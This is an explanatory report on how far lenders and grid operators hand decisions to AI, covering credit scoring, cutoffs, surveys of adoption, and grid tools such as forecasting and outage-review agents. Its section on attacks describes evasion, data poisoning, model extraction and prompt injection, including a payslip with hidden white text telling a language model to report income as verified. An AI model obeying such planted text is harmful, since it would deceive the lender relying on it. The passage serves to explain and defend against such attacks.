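# AI in loan decisions and power-grid control: what is delegated, and what happens if it is attacked or fails

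## What does it mean to hand a loan or grid decision to AI?

Lenders and electricity system operators both base decisions on forecasts. A lender estimates whether an applicant will repay. A system operator, the organisation that balances a power grid's supply and demand and keeps its lines within limits, estimates how much electricity people will use tomorrow and in the next few minutes. Both have used statistical software for decades and now also use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from past data instead of only following rules a programmer wrote.

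The AI comes in two broad kinds, predictive and generative, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to attacks on AI. A predictive system takes in data and produces a number or a category, such as a borrower's chance of default or tomorrow's peak demand. Generative systems produce text and other content. They include large language models, which are used in chatbots and can also read a bank statement or a report on a power cut.

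An output of either kind, such as a 14% estimated chance that a borrower will default, becomes a decision only when a person or other software attaches a consequence to it. Handing a decision to AI means connecting its outputs to consequences, and much depends on how direct that connection is and who can interrupt it.

### One loan application

When someone applies for a $10,000 loan, the lender assesses whether to lend, how much and at what price. This is called underwriting, and it begins with data. The applicant supplies some of it, such as their income, time in their current job, and whether they rent or own their home. Most of the rest comes from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. A credit scoring model then turns the data into an estimated chance of default, or a score based on that estimate.

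*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for US bank examiners, explains how lenders build the traditional kind of model. Its text dates from 2007. The builder gathers past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications, and looks for the characteristics that best separate good from bad. Each answer on the application form then earns points, which add up to the score. The builder has to make an assumption about the rejected applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

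Newer models replace the table of points with machine-learning methods that can pick up more complicated patterns, but the older approach is still in use. *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026), written by employees of the Vietnamese lender Mcredit, treats a simple statistical scorecard as the industry's regulated baseline.

A score by itself only ranks people. To lend on it, the lender must also know the default rate at each score, and matching the two is called calibration. Calibration can be badly off. In an FDIC example, a bureau's chart shows 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score, but among the bank's own customers with that score, 5 accounts in 20 go bad.

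Next comes the cutoff, the line between yes and no. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender 12% of the amount lent, and that a default loses 60% of it. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit on each dollar lent is

0.12 × (1 − *p*) − 0.60 × *p* = 0.12 − 0.72*p*

which is positive only while *p* is below 0.12/0.72, or 16.7%. On the $10,000 loan, an applicant with a 10% chance of default brings an expected profit of $480, and one with a 20% chance an expected loss of $240. With the miscalibrated chart, the lender would expect to make $840 on each such loan (at 1 in 20) and would in fact lose $600 (at 5 in 20).

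Lieli and White, in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, derive the general rule that a lender should approve a loan only if the chance of repayment exceeds 1/(1 + gain/loss). Here that is 1/(1 + 12/60), or 83.3%, which is equivalent to a 16.7% chance of default. Tran and Nguyen state the rule as odds, with the lender accepting when the odds of repayment exceed the loss divided by the revenue, in this case 5 to 1.

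The cutoff therefore depends on the terms of the loan. If a repaid loan earned 20% and the loss stayed at 60%, the lender could accept a default chance of up to 25%. Lieli and White conclude that using a single cutoff for every loan is not the most profitable policy, but observe that lenders customarily do so, often choosing the cutoff by rule of thumb. In their simple model, the terms are fixed and each borrower either repays in full or defaults. In practice, a higher interest rate may push some borrowers into default, so a lender cannot rely on charging more to offset a high risk of default.

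The model supplies *p*, while managers supply the 12 and the 60 and so decide how much risk to accept. The same model can be good enough for one lender's plan but too weak for another's. Tran and Nguyen built a scorecard from a public set of German loan records. When given one good payer and one defaulter picked at random, it scored the good payer higher about 80% of the time. That was enough for a profit target they had set, but not for a second target that combined an approval rate with a ceiling on bad loans.

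Our applicant's estimate is 14%, below the cutoff, so the lender makes an offer, often using the score again to set the amount and the interest rate. At 30%, the lender would have refused the loan. Some lenders also have a person review every application that scores within a set range around the cutoff.

The lender then waits a long time to learn whether the estimate was accurate. For example, FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, rank people by their likelihood of falling seriously behind on payments within 24 months. The lender learns almost nothing about the applicants it refused.

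### One day on the grid

Grids store only a small part of the electricity they carry, and customers have historically not cut their use when the price rises. Operators therefore have to run power stations and lines so that supply matches demand at every moment and in every place, as the *Energy Markets Primer* (2024) explains.

In a conventional grid, large generators spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. According to FERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard*, balancing has to keep the frequency within narrow bounds because equipment tolerates only small deviations.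 Outside those bounds, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. This can cause a cascading failure, in which the outage spreads because each disconnection overloads or destabilises the rest of the grid.

Grid operators start planning each day's electricity supply the day before. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the system operator in American wholesale markets usually forecasts demand, power stations offer to produce electricity for each hour, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that meets the forecast. At PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, engineers and dispatchers then check whether the chosen stations can reliably cover the expected demand, and they may add more. If the forecast is too low, too few stations may be ready to run.

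On the day itself, operators first need to know what the grid is doing. Instruments cover only part of it, and their readings are noisy, so a calculation called state estimation infers the condition of the whole grid from them. Other programs use the result. PJM's dispatchers look about two hours ahead. Every five minutes, PJM sends each plant an electronic signal with the number of megawatts it should be producing. When a plant breaks down, dispatchers call on reserves, such as plants already running below full output.

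Five minutes is far too slow for some events. Generator governors respond to a change in frequency within seconds. Protective relays, which detect faults and open switches, can disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second. If the frequency keeps falling, other relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. No person approves any of these actions. Grid engineers automated the fastest decisions long before AI, but they used machines with fixed settings that an engineer can read and test in advance. Software that has learned its behaviour from data is harder to check in that way.

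An imbalance on the power grid shows up in its frequency almost at once, while a bad credit model can approve the wrong people for a year before they start to default. A wrongly refused applicant can apply to another lender the next day, but a household that has lost power can't switch grids, and neither can its neighbours. Lending errors are harder to notice, but they can recur in every application the model scores.

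### How much the system decides

The delegation level is how much an AI system decides. At the lowest level, the system only advises. A loan officer reads the system's score along with the rest of the file, then decides whether to lend. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, describes the same arrangement for a control room in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Machine-learning tools can give operators recommendations in real time, and the operators make the decisions.

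At the next level up, the system decides, subject to human review. A model approves or refuses a loan, and a loan officer can overturn the result, which lenders call an override. PJM sets its day-ahead schedule in a similar way, first selecting by cost and then having engineers check the selection before the day begins. The selection need not involve AI, but an AI scheduler that replaced it would be at this level.

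At the highest level, the system acts alone. One example, given in the European Union's data protection law, is the refusal of an online credit application without any human intervention. On the grid, the equivalent would be an AI controller that charges and discharges a battery without anyone approving each command.

A lender can use several levels of delegation at once. For example, it may let the software decide alone when an applicant's score is far from the cutoff, and only advise when the score is close to it.

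The official level can also differ from the real one. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the personal data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. But the German court that heard her case had found that banks almost always refused consumers a loan when their score was too low.

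The CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank lends. It reasoned in part that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency that knew how the score worked would not have to explain it to the applicant, and the bank generally could not.

Likewise, if control-room operators accept nearly every recommendation, the software is in effect making the decisions, even if the procedures assign them to the operators. But rare disagreement is weak evidence that operators are careless, because they have little reason to disagree with good recommendations. To judge whether they are careless, one would have to know how often they overrule the software when it is wrong.

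Lenders also have a good reason to keep overrides rare. If a model predicts losses well, each loan approved below the cutoff will probably lose money. The FDIC tells examiners to expect considerable caution with overrides, and regards a high volume of them as equivalent to having no cutoff. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had met. The OCC withdrew the bulletin in April 2026 when it issued *Model Risk Management* (2026). Keeping overrides rare also leaves the human reviewer less room to act as a check on the model.

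### Attacks and errors

Four kinds of attack on AI come up in both sectors. Input manipulation, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion, means changing the data given to a trained model so that it produces a wrong output. For example, a loan applicant might keep borrowed money in an account for a month so that a model reading bank balances counts it as savings. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it makes errors later. For example, an attacker could insert false readings into old meter records and spoil a demand forecast weeks afterwards.

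Model extraction means reconstructing a model's behaviour from its answers or explanations. Someone who submits many slightly different applications and notes which ones succeed can build a rough copy of the model, then test a fraud on it without the lender seeing. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a document or message, and a language model wrongly treats that text as an instruction. For example, a payslip might include, in tiny white type, an instruction to report the income as verified. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted document as a single input.

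All four are attacks on the AI itself, but attacks on the systems around it can also cause harm, even if the AI is working perfectly. An intruder who steals a loan officer's password can change a refusal into an approval, and one who gets into a control-room network may be able to open switches directly. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness*, a set of slides on attacks against AI, states that conventional cyberattacks exploit mistakes or omissions in code, while attacks on AI exploit limits inherent in the algorithms and their reliance on data. A programmer can usually correct a mistake in code once someone finds it, but no similar fix removes a model's dependence on its data.

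Errors can also occur without an attacker. The FDIC describes a case in which some banks did not report their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus. Where the limit was missing, a scoring model might use the customer's highest past balance instead. A customer with a $10,000 limit who owes $1,500 and has never owed more than $2,000 is using 15% of the available credit, but the model would calculate 75%, which could lower the customer's score.

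Real cases can mix these causes. Suppose an intruder breaks into a network of electricity meters and lowers the readings, so that a forecasting model predicts too little demand. The break-in is an ordinary cyberattack, and the false readings are input manipulation. Better passwords might have prevented the break-in, but they would not help with the missing credit limit or the doctored payslip, since the applicant is allowed to send the lender documents. A faulty batch of meters would have given the control room the same low forecast.

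## Which lending decisions does AI make today?

AI approves some small consumer loans without anyone at the lender looking at the application. For other credit decisions, including larger loans, it mostly supplies information to the people who decide. This account comes from 13 banks questioned between May and August 2025 by the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports on one slide that banks "sometimes" automate small retail loans and on another that they "often" do. The banks described their own practices, and the ECB did not assess their answers.

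A loan involves more decisions than approval. The lender must first establish who is applying and what they earn, and later it may have to decide what to do if the borrower can't pay.

### From application to repayment

The lender first tries to rule out fraud, such as an application in a stolen name. Ten of the ECB's 13 banks used AI to detect various kinds of fraud. They relied on established techniques such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. One tree might split applications by whether the phone number is new, then by whether other recent applications gave the same address, and assign a risk to each combination. Each later tree, often one of hundreds, is trained to correct the errors that remain. The prediction is the sum of the trees' contributions.

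Fraud models raise alerts in real time, and investigators follow them up. Even a good model gives them many false alerts to check. If 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest ones, it raises 800 correct alerts and 1,980 false ones. Halving the false-alarm rate would spare 990 honest applicants an investigation. The ECB's banks reported fewer false alarms and lower fraud losses from using AI, though the ECB published no figures for either. All of them kept people involved in some way, but in some cases people reviewed a decision only after it was made, for instance when a customer complained.

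Next, the lender checks the applicant's income against payslips, tax returns or bank statements. Older software could read forms whose fields were in known places. A language model can also find the gross pay on an unfamiliar payslip and pass it on as a number. Errors at this step can affect the lending decision, even though the software doesn't approve loans and lenders may regard its work as clerical. If the model mistakes two weeks' pay of $2,000 for a month's, it records the applicant's monthly income as $2,000 instead of about $4,300, and a credit scoring model that works perfectly may then refuse the loan. The delegation level at this step depends on whether anyone compares the number with the payslip.

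Then comes the score. The traditional credit scoring model is often a logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a weight, adds the weights up to a total *z*, and converts the total into a chance of default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Before the model considers credit card balances, the applicant with the 14% estimate might have a total of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of default. High balances add 0.4, raising the total to −1.8 and the chance to 14%. In this model, adding 0.4 multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5 for every applicant with high balances, whatever else is in their file.

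Gradient-boosted trees can learn how inputs interact without being told which combinations to look for. They may learn, for example, that high balances matter a lot when someone's pay is irregular but hardly at all when it is steady. A logistic regression can include such a combination only if its builder thinks to add it. However, the trees' scores are harder to explain because there is no short list of weights to read, so lenders use additional tools to estimate how much each input contributed.

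Ten of the ECB's banks used AI for credit scoring, and most of the sample reported that their models performed better as a result. They tended to add the new models to their existing tools, at least at first. They did not use generative AI for scoring, citing development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. No bank let a model keep learning after deployment, so a model's rules change only when the bank installs a new version.

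Software can turn a borrower's score into an approval by applying a cutoff. Upstart is a US company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. It fully automated 91% of the loans made through its platform in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

That percentage covers only loans that were made, so it leaves out everyone whom the software refused and everyone who gave up when Upstart asked for more documents. People may therefore handle more than 9% of applications. Upstart describes these loans as involving "no human intervention by Upstart", which does not rule out a check by the bank that provides the money.

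The ECB's banks gave more varied accounts of who approves a loan. Nine described the human role in credit scoring. At four, AI supported the decision without making it, and at one, staff manually reviewed the AI's decisions. One bank had no human in the loop, and the other three chose "other". The banks also disagreed about what "human in the loop" means. For some, it meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked. That employee doesn't review the decision, so by the definition used here the system acts alone.

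A lender can also let the model set the terms. If a default costs 60% of the amount lent, the interest rate that just covers the expected losses is 0.60*p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of default. That is 6.7% for a borrower with a 10% chance of default and 9.8% for one with a 14% chance. The lender then adds its other costs and its profit. For a credit card, the lender also has to choose a limit, and people in financial trouble often borrow up to theirs. If a customer with a 10% chance of default owes $2,000, the expected loss is $120 if the balance stays the same, but $300 if the customer first borrows up to a $5,000 limit.

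Upstart's models adjust both approvals and prices as the economy changes. David Girouard, the company's chief executive, told analysts that the models had responded to economic signals in the third quarter of 2025 by "moderately reducing approvals and increasing interest rates", Barchart reported. When a model serves many lenders, a change in its estimates can affect applicants at all of them at about the same time, whereas a loan officer who becomes more cautious affects only the applicants whose files that officer reviews.

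After paying out a loan, the lender has to service it by collecting payments, answering questions and dealing with missed instalments. It may offer hardship relief, such as lower payments for a few months. Chatbots based on language models can handle much of the conversation with borrowers. A chatbot that only explains the available relief is advising, but one that can grant or refuse a payment holiday is making a credit decision.

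Some firms now use AI agents to handle customer messages. These systems pursue a goal through several steps and can operate other software. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK finance, asked 105 firms about agents in a 2026 survey. DIGIT reported in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) that 16% of the firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to.

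### Using AI and letting it decide

Surveys of AI in finance report very high adoption, mostly because they count any use of AI. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI. In early 2026, the ECB put the figure at more than 85% for the large banks it supervises. The figure in the UK survey was 86%, up from 75% in 2024, although the regulators warned that the two groups of respondents were not directly comparable. A bank can count as using AI because its programmers use a coding assistant, even if its loan officers still make every credit decision.

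Based on the ECB's workshop slides, roughly 15 of the more than 100 banks it supervises directly had reported using AI for credit scoring in production, compared with about 38 for fraud detection. The credit-scoring estimate comes from the ten banks that used AI for this purpose, which made up about 67% of the large supervised banks that had reported such systems in production. The fraud-detection estimate uses the same calculation.

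*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge, is the broadest recent survey. It covers 628 organisations that responded between October 2025 and January 2026: 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. The 352 financial firms rated their own use of AI on a scale from hardly using it, through exploring, piloting and scaling it, to transforming the business with it. Of these firms, 81% were at least piloting AI, but half of those were still at the pilot stage.

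The firms also reported how far they had got with particular uses. Those closest to lending were as follows.

| Use of AI | Fully deployed | Pilot or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Process automation | 32% | 47% |
| Fraud detection | 29% | 28% |
| Customer support | 27% | 46% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% |
| Money-laundering and identity checks | 24% | 28% |

The Cambridge Centre adds the two columns together to get a 54% adoption rate for credit risk and underwriting, but only about a quarter of the firms had fully deployed AI for this purpose. The sample includes insurers, payment companies and others that may make no loans, so the share among lenders could be higher. It could also be lower, because participation was voluntary and, as the Cambridge Centre acknowledges, firms keen on AI may have been more likely to reply. The table also doesn't show how often AI makes the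 decision, because a fully deployed model may only advise a loan officer.

The UK survey comes closer to measuring delegation. Among the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. At 46% of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules. At 22%, they had conditional autonomy, meaning they needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement.

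The 2% figure for UK lenders covers only agents, so it doesn't show how many let software approve loans. A scoring model with a cutoff isn't an agent, because it doesn't plan or choose its next step, but it can still approve a loan without human oversight. An earlier UK survey, from 2024, covered AI in general and found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption in UK financial services* (2024). That share can include systems that sort applications into queues for staff.

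None of these figures gives the share of the world's loans that AI approves alone. The evidence for automatic approval comes from particular lenders and from small consumer loans, and industry-wide surveys mostly measure something broader than automatic approval.

### Why lenders hand decisions over

With a more accurate model, a lender can make money by lending to people it would have refused using a cruder one. Suppose 1,000 people each ask for $10,000, and an older score gives all of them a 20% chance of default. Under the earlier assumptions about gains and losses, the lender expects to lose $240 on each loan, so it refuses everyone. A newer model separates them into 600 people with a 10% chance of default and 400 with a 35% chance. The expected number of defaults is still 200, but the lender can now approve the 600 lower-risk applicants and expect a profit of $288,000.

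The calculation works only if the new estimates are right. If 20% of those 600 people default, the lender loses $144,000. The lender can't easily check the estimates in advance because it has no repayment records for people it refused. A cautious lender might approve a small number of them first and wait a year or two to see whether they repay.

Automation also saves money and time. Software can assess applications at any hour, and each additional one costs little to assess. A borrower who needs to repair a car may take the first offer, so a lender that takes three days can lose customers even if its rates are lower. Automation can also make decisions more consistent, because the same model gives identical applications the same score, while two loan officers might disagree.

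The published evidence for the gains is weaker than the argument for them. The ECB's banks reported better accuracy, but they were assessing their own systems. In the Cambridge survey, 40% of respondents said AI had increased their profits and 43% reported no change. Those answers cover all uses of AI, not just lending. In addition, 55% of the financial firms found it difficult to measure AI's value.

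Upstart, a vendor of lending AI, claims that its product lets lenders approve more borrowers at lower rates. The company's financial filings offer a partial check on this claim. In an amendment to its report for the second quarter of 2026, Upstart disclosed that personal loans from five quarters were on course to miss the return targets it set when it made them. The five were the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024, and the last quarter of 2024. The forecast excluded very small loans. Loans that miss their target can still make money, and a traditional credit score might have done worse with the same borrowers. Still, the disclosure shows that a model's predictions can be wrong for a year's worth of loans, and that investors may learn of it long after the loans are approved.

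Some regulators hope that AI will widen access to credit. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called AI a "force multiplier" for the financial system in remarks that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in May. In July, Bowman (2026) explained in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* that lenders can use alternative data, such as the flow of money through a bank account, to identify people who have a poor credit history or none but enough monthly income to repay a loan. She argued that AI could extend this further as lenders draw on more data and refine their understanding of who is creditworthy. She added that using AI so close to decisions about individual customers raises harder legal compliance problems than its other uses do.

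Bowman described a possibility and gave no figures for how many people it would help. Part of the benefit may come from the data rather than the AI. A plain logistic regression can use bank-account data too, so a fair test would compare the old and new models using the same data on the same applicants. In the Cambridge report, Nouran Youssef and Karim Mouaffak of the Arab Monetary Fund make a case similar to Bowman's for lending to small businesses and informal workers, but they caution that biased or incomplete data can instead reinforce those groups' exclusion.

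### Mortgages and business loans

The savings from automation matter less as loans get larger. With the figures used above, the expected profit on a loan with a 10% chance of default is 4.8% of the amount lent. On a $1,000 loan that is $48, and a $40 manual review would use up most of it. On a $500,000 business loan it is $24,000, enough to pay an analyst for weeks. Margins on large loans are often thinner than this, but the lender can still afford to have someone read the file, and a mistake costs it far more than on a small loan.

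Large loans can also be harder to score. A consumer lender may have hundreds of thousands of past personal loans to learn from, but few past loans closely resemble a proposal to finance a particular hotel. One emerging practice the ECB saw was closer human oversight of larger or riskier applications and more complex products.

Much of the work on such loans is reading and writing, which suits language models. For a business loan, an analyst typically prepares a credit memo, which sets out the company's finances, the purpose of the loan, the collateral and the main risks. A credit officer or committee reads the memo and decides. A language model can draft the memo from the company's accounts and the bank's own records, and the analyst then corrects it. Mortgage staff spend much of their time comparing payslips, tax returns and property valuations. An AI agent could notice that a bank statement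 is missing, ask the applicant for it, and update the file when it arrives.

In the Cambridge survey, 23% of financial firms had put agents into use beyond a pilot and another 29% were piloting them, but the survey doesn't show how many of these agents work on loans. Firms don't need to build the underlying AI models themselves, and 63% had internal workflows that ran on another company's models.

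When a model drafts a memo and an officer signs it, the model officially only advises, but it also influences what the officer knows. Suppose a footnote in the accounts shows that one customer provides 60% of the company's sales, and the draft leaves it out. If the analyst misses the omission, the officer may approve a loan they would otherwise have refused, even if the model never recommends approval.

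Few UK firms expect AI to replace human approval soon. In the survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, no more than 9% expected to be using AI agents to approve customer outcomes within a year.

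## Which grid decisions does AI make today?

On the power grid, AI mostly forecasts and advises. It predicts demand, checks maintenance plans and points engineers to likely problems, while people or machines that follow fixed rules operate the equipment. The main exception is small equipment at the edge of the grid, such as batteries and electric cars, which software charges without anyone approving each command.

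The evidence on grids is thinner than on banks, and much of it comes from operators and vendors describing their own systems. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The commission said the extent of that use was unclear (Utility Dive, *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*). It ordered utilities to list every use of AI and disclose their policies for controlling it. The order covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including demand forecasts as well as controllers.

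New York utilities' first lists of their AI systems were due within 60 days, or by mid-November, with further reports twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utilities also have to say whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning. National Grid, one of the companies covered, said it would provide its list. These lists can show where a utility uses AI, but not necessarily how much the AI decides.

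The main uses, ordered from the furthest from the equipment to the closest, are as follows.

| Use | Example | Delegation level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Battery charge and large flexible loads in Texas | Advises | Production |
| Outage review | Next-day maintenance requests in California | Advises | Production |
| Alarm sorting | A language-model tool from a US research institute | Advises | Public test version |
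| Switching | Rerouting power in French competitions | Acts alone, in simulation | Research |
| Batteries and flexible demand | Battery trading in South Australia | Acts alone within set limits | Production |
| Emergency control | Disconnecting customers to restore voltage, in a US project | Acts alone, in simulation | Research |

### Forecasts

ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast the charge of each battery on the Texas grid and of all of them together. An operator counting on a battery for the evening peak needs to know how full it will be, because a 100-megawatt battery that holds 50 megawatt-hours can run at full output for only half an hour. A second tool forecasts the demand of large loads that can cut their use at short notice, such as cryptocurrency mines. Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

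ERCOT averages the predictions of seven kinds of model. If one model predicts 900 megawatts and another 1,100, and the true figure is 1,000, their errors cancel. Averaging doesn't help when all the models err in the same direction, which is more likely in weather that was rare in their training data. ERCOT runs a separate neural network for some extreme conditions.

Weather forecasts matter because heating and air conditioning drive much of electricity demand. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, announced in September 2026 that it was working with Google to improve its forecasts, Utility Dive reported. The utility's finance chief, Tami Wilson, said that a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that buying emergency power to cover a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

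Google's weather model learns from data instead of calculating the physics of the atmosphere, as conventional models do. A Google executive said that physics-based forecasts work fairly well for a day or two and then quickly lose accuracy. Wilson expected the new tools to save millions of dollars a year, but neither she nor Google reported results from the utility's service area. Santee Cooper also plans to let AI agents carry out some multi-step processes on their own, but declined to say which.

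A forecast doesn't control the grid directly, but a scheduling program may act on it before any engineer notices that the number looks odd. Bad inputs can go unnoticed for a long time even without AI. ERCOT found that most abnormal prices in its real-time market came from faulty data fed into the program that dispatches power stations, and that some of these problems could go undetected for more than six months. It is developing a machine-learning tool to catch them sooner.

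Utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to repair first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Those utilities would struggle to learn from a bad forecast or a missed repair.

### Outage review in California

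The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Companies ask CAISO when they want to take a power station or line out of service for maintenance. Suppose two lines supply a city, and either could carry the whole load. If two crews ask to switch off different lines on the same day, granting one request would be harmless, but granting both would black out the city.

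CAISO receives more than 500 new outage requests for power stations and 200 for transmission lines every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time per day of outages. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 engineering conference panel where CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan spoke. Khuhro is a senior vice president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), the vendor that built CAISO's AI system, Genie.

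Genie divides the review among several agents based on language models. One extracts keywords from a request and its free-text notes, using CAISO's dictionary of operating terms. It can flag a discrepancy if the form lists one transformer but the notes mention a second. Another agent searches past outages for similar equipment, locations and procedures, and a third compiles the results into a nightly report, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

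Staff can also ask Genie questions, such as which requests might limit a particular transmission path tomorrow. The software retrieves relevant passages from operating procedures and past requests, then gives them to the language model with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely and lets staff check the sources. It can still fail if the search misses the right passage or the model's answer misstates it.

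OATI talked to more than 200 CAISO staff over several months, then adapted the models to CAISO's records and built artificial test cases. In July 2025, operators were testing four agents one at a time so that they could trace an error to a particular agent. CAISO's own account dates from this pilot stage. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI would remain advisory and operators would keep the final decision.

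By the 2026 conference, the agents were in production. Khuhro reports that they analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. The agents run modelling and market-impact checks, compare each request with past ones and analyse its keywords. Other agents monitor critical outages as conditions change. Some start an analysis in response to an event, without waiting for a request. The reviewers still make the final decisions.

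Staff still review the requests after Genie's agents finish, so the figures don't show that Genie cut 40 hours of staff time to eight minutes. Khuhro doesn't report how long that review now takes or how often the agents miss a problem. CAISO's account of the pilot doesn't include the eight-minute figure. Latitude Media reported that the first measure of success would be the total time operators spend on reviews, and that CAISO was still working out how long reviews took without the tool.

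When the agents miss a problem, reviewers may miss it too, because the agents' report influences where they look. Suppose that 10 of 500 requests conceal a conflict and the agents flag 8 of those 10. Busy reviewers might study the flagged requests, skim the rest and approve the two dangerous ones that the agents missed. When asked about such misses, the panel's speakers recommended comparing the AI's results with those of established methods, testing each use separately and keeping people in the process.

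### Alarms and advice in the control room

In November 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory grid reliability standards, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper described a surge of research and new products, and a power system that was becoming more complex to run. That same month, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) drew on PJM's own experiments and said that the technology had enormous potential but that operators would not realise all of it overnight.

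Developers have since built language-model tools for work closer to the control room, such as sorting alarms. When lightning hits a line, relays, switches and voltage monitors may all raise alarms within seconds, and an operator has to work out that they share one cause. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, has built a tool called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms. It can, for example, list the alarms in a given hour or find "chattering" ones that keep switching on and off.

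EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presented aLLarMa as a public test version. Some features were at an early stage, including a view of a single substation (a site where power lines meet and equipment changes the voltage). In 2026, EPRI extended the tool from explaining alarms to suggesting basic actions in response.

According to EPRI's slides, the design keeps grid data separate from the language model, which can stop the model from making up a voltage reading. But the model might still misinterpret the question, so the slides' claim that the design eliminates hallucinations (invented answers) seems too strong. On the panel with CAISO, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) warned that language models refer to categories of grid data that don't exist and sometimes write a query in the wrong language. A valid query for the wrong equipment would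 be harder to spot, because it would return real alarms.

PNNL proposes using conventional software to check the AI's advice. Suppose a line is overloaded and an agent suggests opening a switch. The agent passes the suggestion to a power-flow program, which calculates how the current would spread through the rest of the grid. The agent then runs contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or power station in turn. If losing any one of them would cause a new overload, the agent looks for another option. The check can still approve a dangerous action if its data is wrong, for example if the program shows a line as available after a crew has disconnected it.

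The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has proposed a similar approach for eGridGPT, a research system in which a language model suggests actions, simulations test them and an operator decides. In its 2025 review, ERCOT listed language-model advice during emergencies, including advice on disconnecting customers, only as a possible future use. It also cautioned that such models have limited reliability in critical applications because they rely on probabilities and can handle only a limited amount of text at once.

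### Learning to reroute power

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how other lines connect. Suppose 900 megawatts flow between two places by two routes, and the first route has half the electrical resistance of the second. Power divides in inverse proportion to resistance, so the first route carries 600 megawatts and the second 300. If the first route's limit is 550 megawatts, it is overloaded. An operator then changes connections at a substation to lengthen the first route and raise its resistance by half. The first route now carries about 514 megawatts and the second 386, so the operator has removed the overload without paying any power station to change its output.

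The hard part is finding such a change. A substation with ten connections, each of which can go to either of two metal bars, can be arranged in 512 ways. Ten such substations have about 10²⁷ combined arrangements, far too many to test one by one.

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, set up the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions to see whether AI could do this. Many entrants used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. At each five-minute step, an agent sees the state of a simulated grid, then changes something or does nothing. It receives a reward *r* for keeping the grid running cheaply, and its training aims to maximise

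*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *γ* is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. With *γ* at 0.99, a reward about eight hours away still counts for 37% of its full value. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a cheap choice now that leads to a blackout in the evening. In the simulation, a line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which can start a cascading failure.

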